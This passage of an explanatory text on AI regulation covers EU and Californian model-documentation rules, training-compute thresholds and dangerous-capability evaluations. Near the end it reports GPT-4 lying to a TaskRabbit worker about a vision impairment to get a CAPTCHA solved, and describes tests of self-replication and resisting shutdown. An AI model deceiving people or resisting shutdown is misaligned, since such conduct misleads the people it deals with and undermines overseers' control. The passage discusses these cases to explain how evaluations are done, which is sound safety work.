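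These annexes still left companies to decide how much detail to give. In July 2025 independent experts finished a voluntary code of practice, which turns the annexes into a form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Each box shows who may see the answer, and some also show how precise it must be. Most of the descriptive boxes have a recommended length, from 20 words on architecture to 400 on the training process.

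| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of chip use | A range, such as one to three months | Not included |
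| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not included |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | About 200 words | About 200 words | Not included |
| Intended or prohibited uses | About 200 words | About 200 words | About 200 words |

The form thus settles, separately for each fact, who may see it and in how much detail.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keeping each version of a model's documentation for ten years after the model's release. If a firm building on the model needs further information, signatories must normally supply it within 14 days. The code encourages them to consider publishing the information they document, but doesn't require them to publish any of it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI,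 Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta isn't among them, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still produce the documents, but have to show in another way that theirs are adequate.

### California's report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a company that trains one of the largest models to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the report must include contact information and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, and intended uses.

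Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also cover catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that they must disclose the results of their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send a state agency, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

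The statute lets a developer comply by putting the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The California Legislature thus wrote the researchers' invention into law by name. The evidence that researchers influenced European law is less direct. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) had tried to match the contents of model cards to the draft AI Act, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, say that the Act's transparency requirements incorporated their own earlier work. They have an interest in saying so, but their indicators do overlap considerably with the Act's annexes.

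### What the laws kept from the 2018 card

| Heading on the 2018 card | EU form | California report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Kept and expanded | Release date, languages, outputs, contact details |
| Intended use | Kept | Kept |
| Factors (groups and conditions) | Dropped | Dropped |
| Metrics | Dropped | Dropped |
| Evaluation data | Size, source and selection of the test data | Dropped |
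| Training data | Kept and expanded | Dropped |
| Quantitative analyses | No box for results | Large developers: results on catastrophic risk |
| Ethical considerations | Partly: measures against biased or unlawful data | Catastrophic risk only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Partly: products the model should not go into | Restrictions on use |

The EU added compute, energy and the model's size, and California added catastrophic risk and outside evaluators. Both dropped the error rates for different groups of people, which the original card was mainly meant to report. Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, but the form has no box for them. Only developers of models with systemic risk have detailed instructions on reporting results, and those instructions don't mention groups of people.

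The omission can reasonably be defended, because a group's error rate depends on the task, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't choose the task. The AI Act instead requires companies that sell high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to provide accuracy figures for particular groups. But the EU postponed this duty, among others, to December 2027. Until then, a firm can build a hiring tool on a fully documented model without having to document under the AI Act how often the tool is wrong about women or older applicants.

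### How much companies disclose

Even before these laws, developers often left the awkward sections of a card blank. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between published cards and the original proposal. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. It also found that adding detailed cards to models moderately increased downloads, which gave developers some commercial reason to write fuller cards.

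The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, gives the large companies one point for each of 100 facts or practices they adequately disclose. In the third edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

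The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. The researchers also had to compile reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its flagship model, but gave no such figure in 2025.

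Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies published plenty of test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. This matters because a model that has already seen the questions may score well without being capable.

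The Index counts only public information, so it can't show how well companies complete the European form. The AI Office can demand the parameter counts that Google and OpenAI don't disclose to the public. Partnership on AI complains in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors". The EU requires companies to record training compute, for example, but in December 2026 Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, was still urging them to publish it.

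The timing of model cards has also caused disputes. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, although it had promised governments that it would publish safety information about its major models. Google called the release experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later, which critics thought lacked detail, and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments, which Google denied. The parliamentarians could do little more, because the commitments were voluntary and set no exact deadline for publishing a card.

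SB 53 has imposed a deadline since January 2026, but it might not have settled that argument. The law doesn't count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company could still call an early release experimental.

### Empty answers and false ones

A company can complete every section of a model card and tell the reader very little. It could write two hundred words on bias and report only that it applied industry-standard filters and reviewed the results. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated this problem and noted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

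Once the law requires developers to document a model, a regulator can act when the document is missing or false, without first deciding how safe the model ought to be. In California, a large developer that fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes no report breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows larger fines, of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

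These powers work best on the boxes that hold numbers, because a regulator can check one number against another. Suppose a company reports that training took 300,000 chip-days on Nvidia H100s but only 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the chips could have done about 2.6 × 10²⁵. The reported figure is only about 4 percent of that, while large training runs usually reach 30 to 50 percent, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask for the company's records. But to check the 200 words on bias, the AI Office would have to examine the data or test the model itself.

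## Training compute as the test of who is covered

The amount of compute a developer uses to train a model also helps determine the developer's duties. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York will do the same from January 2027. These thresholds help with only the first of the five questions a rule has to answer, which is whom it covers. But legislators had been stuck on that question since 2016 because they lacked a workable definition of AI.

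### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most such models, three numbers multiplied together give a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model reads during training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP, as in the login example. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it, which takes 4 more FLOP per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for working out how the parameter affected the error, and the other two are for passing the error back to the previous layer. The formula leaves out some smaller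 calculations, such as comparing tokens with one another.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and read about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta used about 120 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The model was only 2.3 times as large, but it was trained on 52 times as much text. Its training compute is above the European threshold and below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To reach 10²⁶, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

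The other method calculates compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, as in the earlier example of a regulator checking a company's figures. The research group Epoch AI used it to estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had withheld the actual figure.

When a developer discloses neither the size of the model nor the hardware, outsiders have to estimate training compute from the model's test scores. Epoch AI checked this third method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

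### From a trend to a legal test

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites later data that put the doubling time since 2010 at about six months, which is still a fourfold increase each year.

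Fast growth in an input isn't a reason to regulate it. Research on scaling laws supplied one, by showing that extra compute improved models in a fairly predictable way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When they chose the size of the model well for the compute available, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

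loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks such as translating text or answering questions.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how best to use a fixed amount of training compute. They found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula above, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Gopher took 5.0 × 10²³. A law that measured models by parameter count would have treated Gopher as four times as large as Chinchilla, even though Gopher was the weaker model and the two took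 roughly equal compute to train.

Matthew Scherer suggested in 2016 that rules for testing might exclude systems above some level of computational power, and in 2020 Miles Brundage and his co-authors wanted better measurement of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a much fuller case for governing AI through compute. It also warns that such governance could centralise control over an important technology, and that better hardware and software will gradually weaken many of the mechanisms. But before it appeared, the United States had adopted a compute threshold and the EU had agreed on one. Heim and Koessler noted that only a few papers had proposed such thresholds, so legislators adopted the idea before researchers had examined it closely.

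### The attraction for lawyers

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) suggests that laws use compute thresholds mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A company can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists, but it can estimate training compute before training starts because it has to book and budget for tens of thousands of chips. The AI Act relies on developers being able to make this estimate. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals say that training takes considerable planning, so developers should know beforehand that they will cross the threshold.

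With a single number, companies also know whether the law covers them. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online companion, warns that a test based on several qualitative factors would leave developers unsure whether they were covered and would discourage innovation. New York City's loose definition of a hiring tool is an example of this problem. The EU's Digital Services Act already used a number this way for social media and search, putting extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

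Heim and Koessler add that a compute figure is hard to manipulate. A developer might make its model score slightly worse on a benchmark, but cutting compute without improving its methods would produce a weaker model. The company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much computing was used without seeing the model or its training data.

Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million, and for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price and left out staff and failed experiments, so the real costs would be higher. Few universities or start-ups could pay either amount.

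### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, which brings duties on testing, risk, security and incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
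| European Commission guidelines (July 2025) | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text | Treatment as a general-purpose model, which brings duties on documentation and copyright | In use |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plans and audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Transparency reports and, for large developers, a safety framework | Applies since January 2026 |
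| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two thresholds as SB 53 | Similar duties | Applies from January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order also covered data centres. It applied to any cluster of machines in one place that was connected by a fast enough network and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster with that capacity would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Another Biden administration rule, published in January 2025, used 10²⁶ operations to help decide which models' parameters companies needed a licence to export. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

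The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations meets its legal test, which is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model crosses this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account factors such as its training data and number of users.

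The Commission's guidelines use training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. A draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, and the final text raised it to 10²³. GPT-3, at about three times that amount, would be above it. A program that only plays chess isn't general-purpose, however much compute its training took, because it can't do many different tasks. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as a developer if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than firms normally use to adapt a model.

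California's legislature first tried to combine compute with cost in SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the bill would also have made data centres check the identity of any customer who rented enough compute to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

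### Where the numbers came from

The US Federal Aviation Administration gave detailed reasons for its 400-foot limit on small drones, but no comparable explanation exists for the training compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Hooker (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of the policies with compute thresholds had justified the number it chose.

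The European Commission says that the AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ to cover the most advanced models. Officials had said much the same at a press briefing in December 2023, just after negotiators agreed on the Act. According to a TechCrunch report on the briefing, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission also said that the negotiators never discussed whether the threshold would cover particular models such as GPT-4. The Commission called the figure an initial threshold that it could change later.

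In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶, and only a handful of models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, were above 10²⁵. The American line was therefore just above the largest existing models, and the European line was just below them. The US government wanted to hear about the next generation of models, while the EU wanted to regulate the current one as well. Both seem to have chosen a round number based on where it fell relative to existing models, without measuring how dangerous a model of that size would be.

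The practical difference was large for a while. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that a company above its region's threshold would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies", and that a European developer reached that position with a tenth of the compute.

The lower American threshold for biology had even weaker support. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense, because there was little research on scaling laws for models trained on DNA or protein sequences. Data quality also mattered much more for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them may cover many laboratories.

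### Hooker's critique

Hooker argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Her main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. Falcon 180B (180 billion parameters) scored lower on a public leaderboard than Llama-3 8B (8 billion), and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM (176 billion). Better data and training methods had made up for size. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which makes smaller models, including Aya, although the leaderboard scores were public.

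These comparisons are weaker than they look because they use parameter counts, while the legal thresholds are based on compute. Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama-3 8B took 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the better model still used only about a fifth of the compute. But all four models were below both legal thresholds, so none of the comparisons shows a model escaping regulation while a worse one was regulated.

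DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided a better example a few months later. Its V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and N in the formula counts only those in use. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests that DeepSeek published, with less than a tenth of the compute. A month later DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. The EU's presumption would have applied to Llama but to neither DeepSeek model.

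Hooker also objected that the laws didn't specify how to count FLOP, which left room for manipulation, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Models far below the thresholds can still cause harm, for example by producing toxic text or repeating private information from their training data.

Heim and Koessler accepted much of this. They wrote that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They disagreed with Hooker about what follows, and argued that a threshold should only be used as an initial filter, to identify the few models a regulator should look at. Tests of each model should then determine what safeguards it needs. Harms such as biased hiring or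 copyright infringement call for rules that don't depend on compute, and the AI Act has some.

Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it measures risk badly, since the filter lets regulators ignore thousands of harmless models even if it flags a few safe ones. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the more precise second stage, because nobody has to test it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but that the most advanced language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. DeepSeek's models fit this argument, since they were close behind the leaders and not ahead of them. The filter may therefore catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss imitations trained with less compute a year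 or two later.

### Getting more from the same compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the publicly known methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods and data of 2019 would take about 2 × 10²⁴ with those of 2025. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and the gains may differ at that larger scale.

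Distillation is a more direct way to save compute. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its answers to train a smaller "student". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP that is nearly as capable as a teacher trained with more. Fenwick doubts that developers could avoid the AI Act this way, because the Commission can classify a model by other means. The United States has fewer such alternatives. New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered some distilled models when the governor first signed it, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The amended definition of a frontier model, as the law firm Davis Polk summarises it, depends on whether training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

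The biggest change since 2024 has come after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages.

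Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining, because later stages usually took about 1 percent as much and they didn't expect those stages to let a model catch up with one pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute. The AI Act's recitals instead include all the compute used to improve a model before its release, and the California and New York laws also count later training. Including later training has proved the better choice, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the laws count all operations equally even though one spent on reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one spent on pretraining.

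Training compute doesn't include the compute customers use when they run a model. A model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. If Llama 3.1 405B writes a million tokens of reasoning before answering a hard question, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a fifty-millionth of what its training took. That reasoning may make the answer much better, but it doesn't change the model's legal status. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough compute during use could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, though a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. If a threshold included this compute, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer can't know in advance.

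### Loss as an alternative

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own computer code. For the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

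The loss figures don't show how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better methods. If much of it came from better methods, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 was noticeably stronger than one trained with the same compute a year earlier, but the legal threshold was the same for both. A member of METR's staff, speaking personally, thought efficiency accounted for a very large part of the recent acceleration, and therefore preferred loss to "just compute" as a measure.

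OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the same case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the post that contained the data. He proposed that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, by then chief science officer of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss figures and a list of drawbacks. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic also warned, according to Lorica, that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

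Loss would be a poor test of who is covered for other reasons too. It depends on the sample of text and on how a model splits words into tokens, so figures from two companies may not be comparable. Loss measures a model's ability more closely than compute does, but compute is much easier for a regulator to check, because a cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer used but not the customer's loss.

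### How many models are above the lines

The public usually has to guess how much compute was used to train a model, though the developer may find it easy to measure. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule them out. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the one for Opus 4 was speculative. Epoch AI considered only nine of the 33 estimates precise.

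The number of models above the thresholds has been rising since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months. Experts and some EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The European threshold was supposed to identify the most advanced models in the world, and it would be hard to describe 165 models that way.

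There are reasons to move a threshold in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because equally dangerous models now take less compute to train, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because otherwise it will catch more small developers whose models testing has shown to be safe. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of Parliament. Hooker suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year. This would keep the list of covered models short, but a company could no longer be sure before training whether its model would be covered, since that would depend on what its competitors released.

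### Looking at the company instead

SB 53 adds a revenue test so that small developers avoid its heavier duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" with some basic duties, but the heavier ones apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In New York, earlier versions of the RAISE Act set thresholds based on the cost of compute, such as $100 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test.

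A revenue test is simple, because companies already calculate their revenue. It also compensates for the falling price of compute. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed compute threshold covers poorer companies over time. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have only the basic duties. And if a company's sales passed $500 million in March, the heavier duties would not apply until the following January.

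*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, went further and proposed that the law focus mainly on the company rather than any one model. In Cary Coglianese's terms, the company is already the target of SB 53, and a model is the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would change the trigger to something like the company's spending on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. A company could not then escape the law by distilling its model or by moving compute from training to use. The law would also cover matters not tied to a single model, such as how well the company guards its secrets and what it does with systems it never releases.

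Spending on AI is hard to define, because a carmaker or a search company would have to decide which of its engineers work on AI. Some companies that spend more than $1 billion might be developing AI no more dangerous than self-driving cars, so the law would still need to specify which kinds of AI it covers. A spending threshold could also miss a company like DeepSeek, which built a model close to the best in the world with a small fraction of the usual compute.

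## Capability evaluations as the test of what a model can do

A regulator can use training compute to decide which models to examine, but someone still has to find out what they can do. In 2016 Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre, advised MPs to "test". It is less obvious how to test a model that can write code, answer questions about viruses and talk to strangers online. Since 2023, companies and governments have developed capability evaluations, structured tests of whether a model can do something, often something dangerous. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and California requires large developers to publish what they find. Neither law names a particular test or score.

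### One evaluation, step by step

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described an experiment on biological weapons. Anthropic has since released far stronger models, but this experiment is simple enough to show how the method works.

Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone obtain a biological weapon, so Anthropic used a proxy task. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon, and graders marked each plan against a detailed list of the key steps. Someone who cannot write a sound plan even with the model's help is unlikely to get much further. A good plan doesn't show that its writer could make the weapon, however, because laboratory work takes practical skill that a plan can't supply.

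The testers then had to draw out the model's best performance, a step researchers call elicitation. Released models usually refuse to help with weapons, so Anthropic gave the participants versions without safeguards. A refusal would have shown only that the safeguards worked on that occasion, and attackers often find ways round them. Testers can also write better prompts, give the model tools or train it further on the task. Anyone who tested GPT-3 in its first month would have underestimated it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step.

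A score means little without a comparison. Anthropic compared a control group that could use only the internet with two groups that could also use one of its models. Each group had eight to ten people.

| Group | Average score (percent) | Ratio to the control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25 ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63 ± 13 | 2.53 |

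Finally, Anthropic needed a score that would count as a warning. It had made a rough model of how AI might increase both the number of people able to attempt an attack and their chance of success. From this it estimated that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 scored 2.53, just under the lower figure. Anthropic decided this was too close to rule out the danger, and released Opus 4 with stronger protections under its safety framework.

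That was a sensible decision, because the result was very uncertain. Within the margins on the two averages, the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). Also, because the control group averaged 25 percent, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, so this trial could not have produced the 5 that signalled significant risk.

The warning score is also based on much less evidence than the 400-foot limit for drones. The Federal Aviation Administration knew roughly how high other aircraft fly, but nobody has data on how often people attack with biological weapons that an AI model helped them obtain. Anthropic had to guess, and another company could reasonably have chosen 2 or 4.

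### From benchmarks to dangerous capabilities

A shared benchmark such as ImageNet was usually enough to measure what a narrow system could do. When language models began to do many different tasks, researchers built broader benchmarks. One from 2020 had multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Guessing would have got 25 percent of the answers right. GPT-3 got 44 percent, and in March 2023 GPT-4 got 86 percent. These scores were useful for comparing models, but an official could not infer from them what a criminal might do with GPT-4.

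Greg Brockman had asked the US government to support measurement in 2016, and Jack Clark repeated the request in 2018. In 2021 Clark, by then at Anthropic, and the Cambridge researcher Jess Whittlestone made a fuller case, arguing that AI changes too fast for ordinary lawmaking to keep up. They wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials could spot a harmful product or an important new ability early. They suggested starting with pilot projects. Their proposal would give governments information, but it did not specify what a government should do when it found something alarming.

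Outside testing of a major model for dangerous abilities first attracted wide attention in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had given early versions to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The team, which later became the independent group METR, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power, copy itself and resist being shut down. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

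The team concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at spreading by itself. But its testers could not train the model further for the task, and they never had access to the version that OpenAI released. Shevlane and colleagues report that OpenAI and other testers also examined GPT-4's ability to hack and to buy certain chemicals.

Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues described how such tests could become a routine part of developing AI. The 21 authors included Whittlestone, Clark and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They distinguished between testing whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and testing whether it is inclined to. Tests of inclination, which they called alignment evaluations, are harder because a model has to behave well in every situation it may meet, and testers can only try some of them. For example, a model that says it doesn't mind being shut down may still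 try to prevent it when it has a real chance.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, manipulation, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and recognising when a test is under way. They proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it misbehaved on its own. A regulator who follows this rule can start with what a model can do and leave until later the harder question of what it is inclined to do.

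They also proposed when to test. Developers would examine smaller models before a large training run, test the new model at intervals during training and again before release, and repeat the tests after any update that might increase the risk. A worrying result could delay the training or the release. Regulators could set a minimum period for testing and require outside audits. A statute can require testing at these set points even if the tests themselves keep changing.

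### Government testers

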